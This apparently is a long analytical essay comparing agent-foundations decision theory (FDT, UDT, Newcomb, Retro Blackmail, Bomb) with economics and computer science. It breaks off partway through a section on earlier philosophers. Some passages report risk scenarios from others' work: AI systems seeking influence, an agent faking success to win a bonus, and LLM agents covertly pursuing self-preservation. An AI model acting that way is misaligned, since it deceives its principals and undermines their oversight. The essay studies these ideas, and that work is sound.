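Take a bidder who values the item at $100, and let *b* be the highest bid from anyone else. If she bids *x*, her gain is

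100 − *b* if *x* > *b*, and 0 if *x* < *b*

Her own bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids $120 instead of $100, the change matters only when *b* is between $100 and $120. If *b* is $110, for example, she wins and loses $10. If she bids $80, the change matters only when *b* is between $80 and $100, and then she misses out on a profit. So she can never do better than bidding $100. When everyone reasons like this, the item goes to the person who values it most.

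This result has all three of the features that the defense claims for alignment research. Vickrey wrote down the rules, anyone can run an auction with them, and the advice to bid honestly holds whatever the rivals bid. The guarantee covers only a bidder acting alone, and it fails if the two highest bidders agree beforehand that one of them will bid nothing.

Economists have also put such designs to use. Roth (2002) explained in *The Economist as Engineer* that people had recently begun asking economists to design markets as well as analyze them, and that the designers took on a "responsibility for detail" that theorists can avoid. His main cases were the national system that places new American doctors in hospitals and the government's auctions of radio spectrum.

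In the basic procedure for placing doctors, each doctor applies to her first choice, and each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and this continues until every doctor has a place or has nowhere left to apply. No doctor and hospital would then both prefer each other to the match they got. But when two married doctors want jobs in the same city, there may be no arrangement with this property. A similar problem arises in spectrum auctions when a bidder wants one license only if it also gets the neighboring one. Roth argued that designers need experiments and computation as well as game theory to handle such cases.

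The only part of the defense that survives here is the difference between designing rules and designing players. Vickrey and Roth took the players and their preferences as given. Researchers in agent foundations take the situation more or less as given and want to design the player. Economists come closer to this when they study delegation, because they then choose what the agent is rewarded for.

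### Delegation as a test case

In a principal-agent problem, one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from his and whose work he can't fully observe. For example, suppose a project is worth $100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can work, which costs her $10 in effort and gives an 80% chance of success, or shirk, which costs her nothing and gives a 40% chance. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds. He can pay a bonus *w* for success, but he can't fine her for failure. She will work if

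0.8*w* − 10 ≥ 0.4*w*

so the bonus has to be at least $25. Her expected pay is then $20, which is $10 more than the effort costs her. If he could watch her, he could pay her just $10 for working. Economists call the extra $10 an agency rent.

The economist Robin Hanson brought this literature into a dispute with Paul Christiano. In 2019 Christiano had described a possible catastrophe in which AI systems get better at pursuing easily measured goals at the expense of what people want, while some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that these were agency failures, which economists had studied at length without finding that smarter agents cause worse ones. Their models typically assume that the agent reasons perfectly, like the worker in the example above, and still produce only modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old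 monarch hiring people to run the kingdom, and argued that it is far from obvious that the child does worse by hiring cleverer people. So he thought the burden of argument lay with those who said that AI was different.

Hanson complained that Christiano had overlooked a literature that seemed to count against him, not that he had repeated an old result. One could reply that the economists were asking a different question, but someone has to check what they asked. Carlier and Davidson (2020) did this in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* by searching the literature and consulting economists.

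Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano, who said that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, grow rich, and end up with more influence over the future than humans have, perhaps after a conflict. Economists study how large the rents are, not what agents later do with them, so Carlier and Davidson concluded that the models neither support nor undermine this part of his scenario.

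They then considered a different worry, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an AI will find a disastrous way to achieve its goal that its designers hadn't thought of. In the example, this would be a third option that the principal doesn't know about. The agent can fake a success at a cost of $1, which later does the principal $1,000 of damage. With a bonus of $25, faking earns her $24 and honest work earns her an expected $10, so she fakes a success and the principal pays her the bonus for it.

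Carlier and Davidson consulted the economist Daniel Garrett, who said that a model like this is easy to write down. He suggested that economists may have paid it little attention because the conclusion follows immediately, and he warned against treating this lack of attention as proof that it can't happen. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the models assume away the danger, because in almost all of them the principal knows every action the agent could take.

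A commenter on the post objected that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it explained much. They added that a model can be useful even when its conclusions are obvious, as with supply and demand. Another reader pointed out that much of the post depends on its authors not having found certain papers, and that it doesn't describe how they searched.

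At least one important paper, Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), does deal with unknown actions. Carroll studied a principal who knows only some of the agent's options and judges each contract by the least it could bring him. He proved that the best contract gives the agent a fixed share of the output. Suppose in the example that she gets half. Working brings her $40 on average, or $30 after the cost of effort. She will take an unknown action only if it leaves her at least as well off, so her half of the output must be worth at least $30, and therefore so must his. This is a worst-case guarantee about an agent with unforeseen options, which is a large part of what alignment researchers want. But it holds only if the principal can measure everything he cares about, so it fails if the $1,000 of damage doesn't show up in the measured output.

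### Incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) took up the problem of things that nobody measured or foresaw. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people fail to think of some circumstances, can't afford to cover others, and leave out what no court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers write incomplete reward functions for much the same reasons. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

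Some results from economics apply almost directly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an agent has several tasks and only some are measurable, strong rewards for those can draw effort away from the others. It may be better, for example, to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to students' test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car, whose designers might have to weaken the reward for speed because they can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. So economists had already studied how strongly to reward the measurable part of a job, which AI designers also have to decide.

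Another example concerns human control. In a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, an agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed principal may overrule her. Researchers on shutdown usually assume that an AI predicts human intervention from people's past behavior. The economic model suggests that the AI's beliefs about what the human knows also matter, and could affect whether it shares information with the people who can switch it off.

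Economists' solution for some cases is to sell the firm to the agent. The agent in the example would pay up to $70 for the project, because if she works she can expect $80 from it, less $10 for her effort. Since she then keeps the whole result, she has every reason to work. This requires that she has the money and doesn't mind risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for an AI is to give it the true human utility function. That restates the alignment problem, because nobody knows how to write that function down.

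The analogy also fails because human agents can fill gaps in their instructions. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase that appears in its path, while a human whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. She knows that her employer, a court or her neighbors would treat breaking the vase as a breach, so her contract has an implied term about vases. Contract theorists can rely on this knowledge because human agents already have it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI that can consult human norms in a similar way. Economists had no need to ask the design question of how to build such an agent.

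Some of the economists' assumptions hold quite well for AI:

- The agent's interests differ from the principal's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this is true of any system whose written reward departs from what people value, not only of futuristic ones.
- The principal can't observe everything the agent knows and does.
- The agent works for pay. AI systems don't earn wages, but Carlier and Davidson think computing power could play the same role in the models.
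- Competition limits rents. It might limit them more for AI, because copying a program is easier than training another worker.

Others fail, or hold only in some scenarios:

- The principal knows what the agent could do. This is false in the scenarios that worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky.
- The principal is at least as capable as the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party.
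- Somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argued that Hanson's case depends entirely on institutions or rivals that can restrain AI agents. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption is plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people. A commenter replied that the real "contract" with an AI is the motivation its designers give it, which needs no court.
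- The agent brings her own preferences. Designers set an AI's goal, so in principle the relationship could be fully cooperative.

The last contrast may be weakening. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that agents built on large language models acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and pursue them covertly. If they do, the economists' picture of an agent with private aims fits them rather well. The paper also argues that recent terms such as "covert subversion" describe things already defined in mechanism design.

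The debate gives the defense some support. Hanson was too quick to draw conclusions about AI from economic models, and seeing why required comparing assumptions. But that comparison also produced results that AI designers can use.

### Computer science

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked the design question almost word for word in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), before MIRI existed. Perfect rationality is a poor target for a builder because working out the best action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. Russell and Subramanian proposed to look for the best program instead of the best action. Given a machine *M*, an environment *E* and a utility function *U*, a program is bounded optimal if it is

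argmax V(Agent(*l*, *M*), *E*, *U*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run

where Agent(*l*, *M*) is the behavior that results from running *l* on *M*, and V is the expected utility of that behavior in *E*.

One of their examples was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second. A careful program takes two seconds per letter and is right 99% of the time, and a quick one takes half a second and is right 90% of the time. The careful program can handle only every other letter, so it sorts 49.5% of the mail correctly, and the quick program is better. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program keeps up and is better, so which program is rational depends on the machine it runs on.

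Russell and Subramanian also constructed good programs for restricted kinds of environment, including ones with a deadline that isn't given to the program in advance. The program runs a procedure for one second, then starts again with two seconds, then four, and so on. If time runs out before the 16-second run is finished, the program can use the result of the 8-second run, and less than 31 seconds have passed. In general, the last finished run lasted at least about a quarter of the available time. As long as more time gives a better answer, a machine four times as fast does as well as one given the deadline in advance. They defined a worst-case version of their standard too.

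They were therefore asking how to construct an algorithm, and in one version how to do so for the worst case. But they assumed that the utility function comes from outside and that the environment responds only to what the agent does. The second assumption excludes predictors who read the agent's program before the agent acts, and opponents who read one another's code.

Worst-case questions are older still. In the 1930s and 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose a light bridge will cost $1 million in mild weather and $10 million if there are storms, and a heavy bridge will cost $4 million either way. The minimax choice is the heavy bridge. But if the engineer knows that the chance of storms is only 10%, the light bridge has an expected cost of $1.9 million, and the rule looks too cautious. Greene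 makes this point about a related rule, minimax regret, arguing that even someone who accepts it when she doesn't know the probabilities should drop it when she does.

In adversarial online learning, computer scientists turned the worst case into an algorithmic question. A learner has *N* advisers and makes a choice in each of *T* rounds. In every round an opponent assigns each adviser a loss between 0 and 1, and he can do so in whatever way hurts the learner most. The learner gives each adviser a weight, follows one at random in proportion to the weights, and then shrinks the weights of those who did badly. If she shrinks them at the right rate, her expected total loss exceeds that of the best single adviser by at most

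√(½ *T* ln *N*)

With 10 advisers and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. The difference between her loss and the best adviser's is called regret. The proof requires no assumption about how the losses arise.

This guarantee doesn't cover a kind of loss that matters for decision theory. Suppose the learner faces Newcomb's problem every day, and the predictor fills box B according to her record. One adviser always says to take both boxes, and the other always says to take only B. For any sequence of boxes, the first adviser earns $1,000 more per round. A learner with low regret must therefore end up taking both boxes almost every time, and the predictor will leave B empty. She would have done far better by always taking only B, but her regret doesn't include this loss, because it compares the advisers on the boxes she actually faced.

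Computer scientists found this gap too. In 2012 Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari defined policy regret, which compares how the learner did with how she would have done if she had followed one adviser throughout and her opponent had reacted accordingly. They proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory, since he might punish her forever for her first move. A learner can keep it low against opponents who remember only a limited number of rounds. Newcomb's original predictor differs from both kinds of opponent because she has a model of the agent before the agent acts.

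### Which contrasts survive

| Work | What it designs | Constructive | Algorithmic | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy: Greene | Decision theories | Partly | Only for limited agents | No, it uses averages |
| Philosophy: Pollock's OSCAR | A reasoning program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Economics: auctions and matching | Rules for existing players | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Economics: delegation | Rewards for existing agents | Yes | Rarely the aim | Rarely, but Carroll's is |
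| Computer science: bounded optimality | Programs | In restricted cases | Yes | In one version |
| Computer science: online learning | Programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Academics did not leave the design question alone. None of the three features separates agent foundations from computer science, and each also appears somewhere in economics. Only philosophy differs much from agent foundations on any single feature. Neither Greene nor Pollock offered worst-case guarantees, and Greene expressly set aside the question of which agent to create.

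The better contrasts concern what each field took as given. Economists start with agents who already have preferences and common sense, whereas someone building an agent has to supply both. Russell and Subramanian start with a utility function and an environment that doesn't inspect the program. A defender of agent foundations can point to problems where these assumptions fail, such as problems involving predictors, copies or successors of the agent. This defense is narrower than the one about is and ought, and she would have to make it separately for each topic. It also helps less in decision theory, because philosophers had been arguing about an agent facing an accurate predictor since 1969.

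## Does choosing which agent to build differ from judging which act is rational?

Suppose an engineer is designing a machine that will face Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time will inspect the finished design before deciding whether to put $1,000,000 in box B. The engineer can build a one-boxer, which takes only box B, or a two-boxer, which takes both.

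She can expect $990,000 from a one-boxer and $11,000 from a two-boxer, the same figures that EDT gives for the agent's own choice. But here a supporter of CDT accepts them too, because the design causes the prediction, and so she builds the one-boxer. The predictor hardly needs any skill for this. If *q* is the chance of a correct prediction, the one-boxer earns more when

*q* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

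which is true whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

The same engineer expects her machine to act irrationally when it takes only one box. The predictor has already left by the time the machine reaches the boxes, so it would get $1,000 more by taking both. Her views are consistent because building a machine and taking a box are different acts with different effects. So under CDT the design question and the question about the act have different answers here, as the different-questions defense requires.

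### Would everyone build the same agent?

Christiano went further. He thought that even supporters of CDT wouldn't want an AI to use it, so the two communities would agree about updatelessness once they asked how to build an AI. They do agree in the example above, but only because the predictor looks at the design after the engineer has finished it.

Suppose instead that the predictor studied the engineer last week, predicted which machine she would build, and filled B or left it empty accordingly. Whatever is in B, a two-boxer will now earn $1,000 more than a one-boxer, so a CDT engineer builds the two-boxer. An EDT engineer treats her choice of design as evidence of what the predictor predicted. If the predictor is 99% accurate about engineers, she again expects $990,000 from a one-boxer and $11,000 from a two-boxer, so she builds the one-boxer.

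Which agent an FDT engineer builds depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. If the predictor uses a model of her reasoning, she builds the one-boxer. If it relies on a gene that inclines engineers to build one-boxers, she treats the gene as a mere correlation, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, and builds the two-boxer. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting people rely on such correlations, since a predictor can do better than chance by knowing someone's nationality or past choices.

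| When and how the predictor decides | CDT engineer builds | EDT engineer builds | FDT engineer builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards, from the finished design | One-boxer | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| Beforehand, from a model of the engineer's reasoning | Two-boxer | One-boxer | One-boxer |
| Beforehand, from a gene she can't check for | Two-boxer | One-boxer | Two-boxer |

Real engineers may not know whether the prediction is still to come. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, treats the original problem as a game in which the agent assigns a probability to the order of moves, and finds that she takes one box or two depending on whether that probability passes a threshold. The same reasoning works for a CDT engineer. Let *r* be her probability that the predictor will inspect the finished design. If so, a one-boxer earns $979,000 more than a two-boxer, and if not,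 it earns $1,000 less. She therefore builds it when

979,000 × *r* > 1,000 × (1 − *r*)

or when *r* is above roughly 0.001. A 1% chance of an inspection is more than enough. So Christiano may be right about most of the machines that people will actually build, but only because of the odds and the stakes. The engineers still disagree about what makes a design good.

Copies cause a similar problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an engineer writes the code for a machine that will play against an exact copy of itself. If she writes it before the machine is copied, a cooperator will get 2 and a defector will get 1, so under CDT she writes a cooperator. If she can alter only one of the machines after the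 copying, under CDT she reprograms it to defect, because the change doesn't affect the other machine.

Now suppose two engineers at different companies each build one of the players. They had the same training and are almost certain to make the same choice. Under CDT each builds a defector, since neither design affects the other, and each machine gets 1. Under EDT both build cooperators, and each machine gets 2. FDT gives the same result as EDT if the engineers reach their decisions by the same reasoning. The engineers can't avoid the philosophers' dispute by asking what to build instead of what to do, because choosing a design is itself an act. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Brian Skyrms with the general point that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem.

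Garfinkel came to have similar doubts. He had said it wasn't obvious that rival criteria would recommend different AI systems, but later in the same discussion he was "less sure" how far they should converge. He still thought all of them favored building machines that take one box and twins that cooperate with each other. But he suspected they might diverge where parties cooperate without any causal contact, as the two engineers would have to, and he said his thoughts on this weren't settled.

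### Self-effacing theories

A criterion of rightness is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people sometimes do best to follow a procedure that will make them act wrongly. The engineer who builds a one-boxer shows that CDT is self-effacing. Many people think utilitarianism is too. Someone who calculates the total happiness from every act will waste a lot of time and lose her friends' trust, so she may produce more happiness by not calculating.

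Philosophers knew about such theories long before FDT. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit thought taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. The man faces the design question on a small scale, since he is choosing what sort of agent to be for the next few minutes.

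Supporters of FDT count self-effacement against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter and ask whether she would want to follow CDT for a while and pay. She wouldn't, because she expects people would blackmail her more often if her algorithm led her to pay. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, an FDT agent never wants to switch in "fair" problems, which are roughly those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand.

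Garfinkel thought this was a fairly weak argument against CDT as a criterion. If agents who run CDT do badly, they shouldn't run it. To conclude that CDT gives a false account of rational acts, one also has to assume that the true account is never self-effacing. But that assumption conflicts with another plausible principle, which he called "Don't Make Things Worse" and which says that it is irrational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. An agent who sees that both of Newcomb's boxes are full and takes only one breaks this principle. Garfinkel concluded that no criterion can satisfy both principles. He found "Don't Make Things Worse" much more compelling, though he could only appeal to intuition to support that preference.

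Bensinger replied that a CDT agent who could choose her future policy would choose one that sometimes makes things worse, so she would give up the feature that made CDT attractive. Garfinkel saw nothing odd in this, since he thought it could be rational to commit to acting irrationally later. An engineer doesn't need to settle that argument, because both sides agree that CDT isn't always the procedure to install, but she does need to know what to install instead.

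### Son of CDT and Retro Blackmail

Designers might hope to leave the choice of decision theory to the machine. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and can rewrite its own code will see that it should stop following CDT if it expects someone to copy it or predict its behavior. People in these debates call the resulting agent "son of CDT".

Soares and Fallenstein worked out that an agent that rewrites itself at time *t* will from then on do whatever a causal calculation made at *t* would have recommended. It takes account of copies and predictions that depend on its code after *t*, and treats earlier ones as independent of what it does. Suppose one predictor scans the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and another predictor scans it on Wednesday. The agent will take both boxes from Monday's predictor and only one from Wednesday's, even if the two predictors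 are equally accurate.

Bensinger saw no principled reason to draw a line at the moment of rewriting. In his example, a woman adopts the rule at 20 and later votes alongside people who reason much as she does. He thought she would coordinate with them to the extent that their similarity arose after she turned 20, but not to the extent that it came from growing up together. Garfinkel doubted that she would coordinate even if the similarity arose later, because changing herself doesn't cause the other voters to change. Garfinkel seems to be right under Soares and Fallenstein's definition, unless she had influenced the other voters herself.

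Soares and Fallenstein were answering the objection to their own research that programmers needn't study decision theory if an intelligent system can repair its own way of making decisions. Their counterexample is the Retro Blackmail problem. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million from the system will stop the virus. The researcher is cautious, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

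The system would benefit from rewriting itself to refuse, because the researcher could predict the rewrite from the original code and would then leave the system alone. But a CDT system reasons that he is studying the old code, which it can no longer affect. If he expects it to refuse, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. If he expects it to pay, he will release the virus, and refusing would then lose it $150 million instead of $100 million. So it doesn't rewrite itself, the researcher foresees this, and it loses $100 million. If it is certain that the blackmail is coming, it will even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse.

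Son of CDT does no better, because the researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which is already in the past by the time the system exists and can reason about the problem.

Unlike the system, a human engineer who accepts CDT and is still writing the original code will make the system refuse, because the researcher will read what she writes. Her mistake would be to build a CDT system and rely on it to improve itself. But if the researcher made his prediction by studying her before she wrote anything, she would have the same problem under CDT as the system.

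Retro Blackmail also counts against Christiano's claim of agreement, even though he limited it to updatelessness. Soares and Fallenstein consider an updateless version of CDT, which chooses a whole policy by its causal effects. This version refuses ordinary blackmail, where the researcher reads the code the system is now running, but it still pays in Retro Blackmail. So two engineers might both want an updateless machine but disagree about which one to build.

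The researcher in this story needs remarkable skill to deduce from old code how a system would rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein made him a perfect predictor for simplicity, and they point out that less accurate predictors can cause similar trouble. For example, an AI might face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know it well enough to match its choice 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, its expected payoff would be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperated and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it defected, but under CDT it would still defect.

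### The Bomb case

The two questions differ much more sharply in MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent has to take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but may contain a bomb that will burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion cases.

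The agent can see a bomb in Left. The predictor has left a note explaining that the bomb is there because the agent was going to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behavior again. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left, because if her algorithm output "Left", the predictor's simulation of her would also have taken Left, and there would be no bomb.

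As a design, this is hard to beat. Let *D* be the cost of her death in dollars. An agent who takes Left whatever she sees meets a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake, so the design has an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × *D*. An agent who takes Right whatever she sees always pays $100. So the design that takes Left is better *ex ante* unless

10⁻²⁴ × *D* > 100, or *D* > 10²⁶

The world produces roughly $10¹⁴ of goods and services a year, so her death would have to cost as much as a trillion years of world output. If her death costs $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use for a life, the expected cost is a tiny fraction of a cent.

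But the agent who sees the bomb is choosing between burning to death and paying $100, not between designs. MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. He thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy it, and that FDT's advice here is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

An engineer would also consider a third design, which takes Left if it is empty and Right if there is a bomb in it. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees, and this turns out to matter a great deal:

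| Design | Expected cost if the simulation sees an empty box | Expected cost if the simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
| Always take Right | $100 | $100 |
| Take Left unless there is a bomb in it | 10⁻²⁴ × $100 | About $100 |

If the simulation sees an empty box, the third design is the best of the three. The simulation takes Left, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent pays $100 only when the predictor makes one of its rare mistakes. The commenter says that in this version UDT also gives the sensible answer, recommending Right to an agent who sees the bomb. It gives the absurd answer, Left, only if the simulation sees a bomb, because then an agent who would avoid the bomb causes the predictor to put it there.

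Demski defended the absurd answer too. He said that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he called the "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they cope with the whole construction. In Bomb, the error rate implies that agents who take Left nearly always find the box empty and save $100. He compared someone who complains about the exception to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and says the bet no longer looks rational.

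Some decision problems can't be set up for certain agents. For example, a blackmailer who never makes mistakes and threatens only people who will pay can't threaten someone who would refuse. Demski thinks ruling out a problem this way can be a merit in a decision theory, because a person who follows the theory never faces the bad situation.

This requirement suits an engineer, but it doesn't refute Guaranteed Payoffs, which is a principle for someone who already knows what each option will bring. MacAskill made his agent the last person in the universe so that she couldn't gain anything later by taking Left. In Garfinkel's version, the predictor offers a prize of a million dollars. He thought it would be rational to take a pill beforehand that made you the sort of person who would set off the bomb, but irrational to set it off.

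MacAskill also separates the two verdicts, and he supports the different-questions defense on one point. He writes that academic decision theorists don't say much about what sort of agent to become, and that the rationalist community's attention to this question is distinctive and good. But he doesn't think the question calls for a new theory. One can judge acts, agents and anything else by their expected utility under CDT, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, it may be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. But global CDT has the same weakness as son of CDT. Under either, only causal effects from now on count in deciding what an existing system should turn itself into, so the system still pays in Retro Blackmail.

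### Schwarz's rival design

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, prefers a test that is nearly the opposite of Demski's. In the comments under his *On Functional Decision Theory*, he suggests comparing theories over a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. Someone who has already received a blackmail letter is better off paying if the price is low and she will never be in such a situation again. Someone looking at two full boxes is better off taking both. Schwarz admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

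He agrees that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. But he thinks an engineer could also build agents who resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins by keeping CDT and changing what the agents care about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner and her clone each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she cares about the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Silence is then never worse than confessing, and it is much better if the clone stays silent too.

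Pride can likewise protect an agent against blackmail. If the victim would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay, refusing is his best act under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz says that to make a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others". This agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

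One commenter objected that this gives up the distinction between goals and strategies, and so leaves no standard for evaluating decision theories. The commenter compared thought experiments to unit tests, small checks programmers run on each part of a program, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

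Schwarz had both evolution and AI in mind, but the objection about goals is more serious for AI. Evolution could give people pride and sympathy because people were not made to serve a further purpose. An engineer usually wants a machine to serve somebody else's goals, and goals of its own may get in the way. For example, a machine that would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay him might also reject a reasonable settlement with someone it had mistaken for a blackmailer.

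Schwarz concludes that the best design depends on the environment, on how one measures success and on what the agents care about. *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* contains his clearest example of how the environment matters, which he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if and only if a demon has found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everybody takes both boxes here. If the demon is right, an agent who would take both in the original problem gets $1,001,000, and an agent who would take one gets $1,000.

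Suppose an engineer's machine will face one of these problems, and that neither the predictor nor the demon makes mistakes. If *v* is the probability that it faces Newcomb's Revenge, a machine that one-boxes in the original problem can expect

(1 − *v*) × 1,000,000 + *v* × 1,000

and a machine that two-boxes in it can expect

(1 − *v*) × 1,000 + *v* × 1,001,000

The first is larger only if *v* is below about 0.49975. So she should build the one-boxer only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge.

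Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude Newcomb's Revenge as unfair, because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than Newcomb's original problem. Either way, an engineer has to plan for it if it might happen, as with the cases that Greene sets aside. A commenter gave a better reply, which was that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare, whereas people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust. Those decisions are rather like Newcomb's problem. Schwarz wondered how much this reply depends on assuming that people care only about money or years in prison. Many people already care about integrity and each other, so they behave well without FDT.

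### When the answers differ

According to CDT, the best machine to build sometimes acts irrationally if somebody responds to its design after the engineer chooses it and before the machine acts. Examples are a predictor who inspects the finished machine and a blackmailer who reads its code. If nobody responds to the design, and computing time doesn't matter, the best machine is one that always performs the rational act. The same is true if the response came before the engineer's choice, because a CDT engineer then has no more influence over it than the machine will have. She still has to choose between CDT, EDT and FDT in that case, and she needs the philosophers' arguments about acts to do so.

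For someone who accepts UDT, the two questions hardly differ, because the policy by which she judges acts is also the one she would install. FDT is similar, but Schwarz has an example where it gives a designer poor advice. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he values his life even if it is miserable. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children. An engineer who could redesign only the man, and only after his birth, would make him childless and happy. One commenter objected that the example can't be used to compare FDT with CDT, because the payoffs depend on which theory the agent follows. Not having children leads to a good life for a CDT agent, but means that an FDT agent is never born.

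How much the two questions differ depends partly on which theory of rational acts is correct. They differ a lot if CDT is correct, as Garfinkel was inclined to believe, and only a little if UDT or FDT is. The people whose work the defense is meant to protect mostly accept UDT or FDT, so their own view supports the defense less than their critics' view does.

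## Did functional and updateless decision theory add to philosophers' earlier proposals?

FDT and UDT added something, but philosophers had already proposed much of what they are best known for. David Gauthier, Edward McClennen, Justin Fisher and Christopher Meacham had each described agents who do what looked best in advance, even when another act would now give a better result. None of the four was trying to build a machine, so their work is a good test of whether asking a different question leads to a different answer.

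### Four earlier proposals

Gauthier asked in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) why people should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. He compared straightforward maximizers, who break agreements whenever they gain by it, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate only with people they believe are also constrained. Which of these dispositions benefits a person more depends on how well people can recognize them in each other.

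Take Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma again, with 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose half the population is constrained. Two constrained people recognize each other 80% of the time and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20% of the time, and otherwise they both defect. The expected payoffs are

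constrained: 1 + ½ × 0.8 × 1 − ½ × 0.2 × 1 = 1.3

straightforward: 1 + ½ × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

so the constrained disposition is the better one to have. Gauthier concluded that acting on it is rational too, even on an occasion when cheating would pay.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen considered people whose preferences shift predictably between planning and acting. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 34% chance of getting to choose between the certain $2,400 and the gamble, and otherwise gets nothing. Beforehand, she plans to gamble, because that gives her a 33% chance of $2,500. If the choice comes up, she wants the certain money. She could abandon her plan, or pay someone in advance to hold her to it. McClennen's resolute chooser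 gambles because that was her plan, so she doesn't need to pay anyone.

Fisher set out to repair Gauthier's theory in his manuscript *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He judged an act by the disposition it comes from and defended this theory as a rival to CDT. An agent disposed to take one box in Newcomb's problem already had that disposition when the predictor examined her, so her disposition can cause the predictor to put the million in the box, though her act can't.

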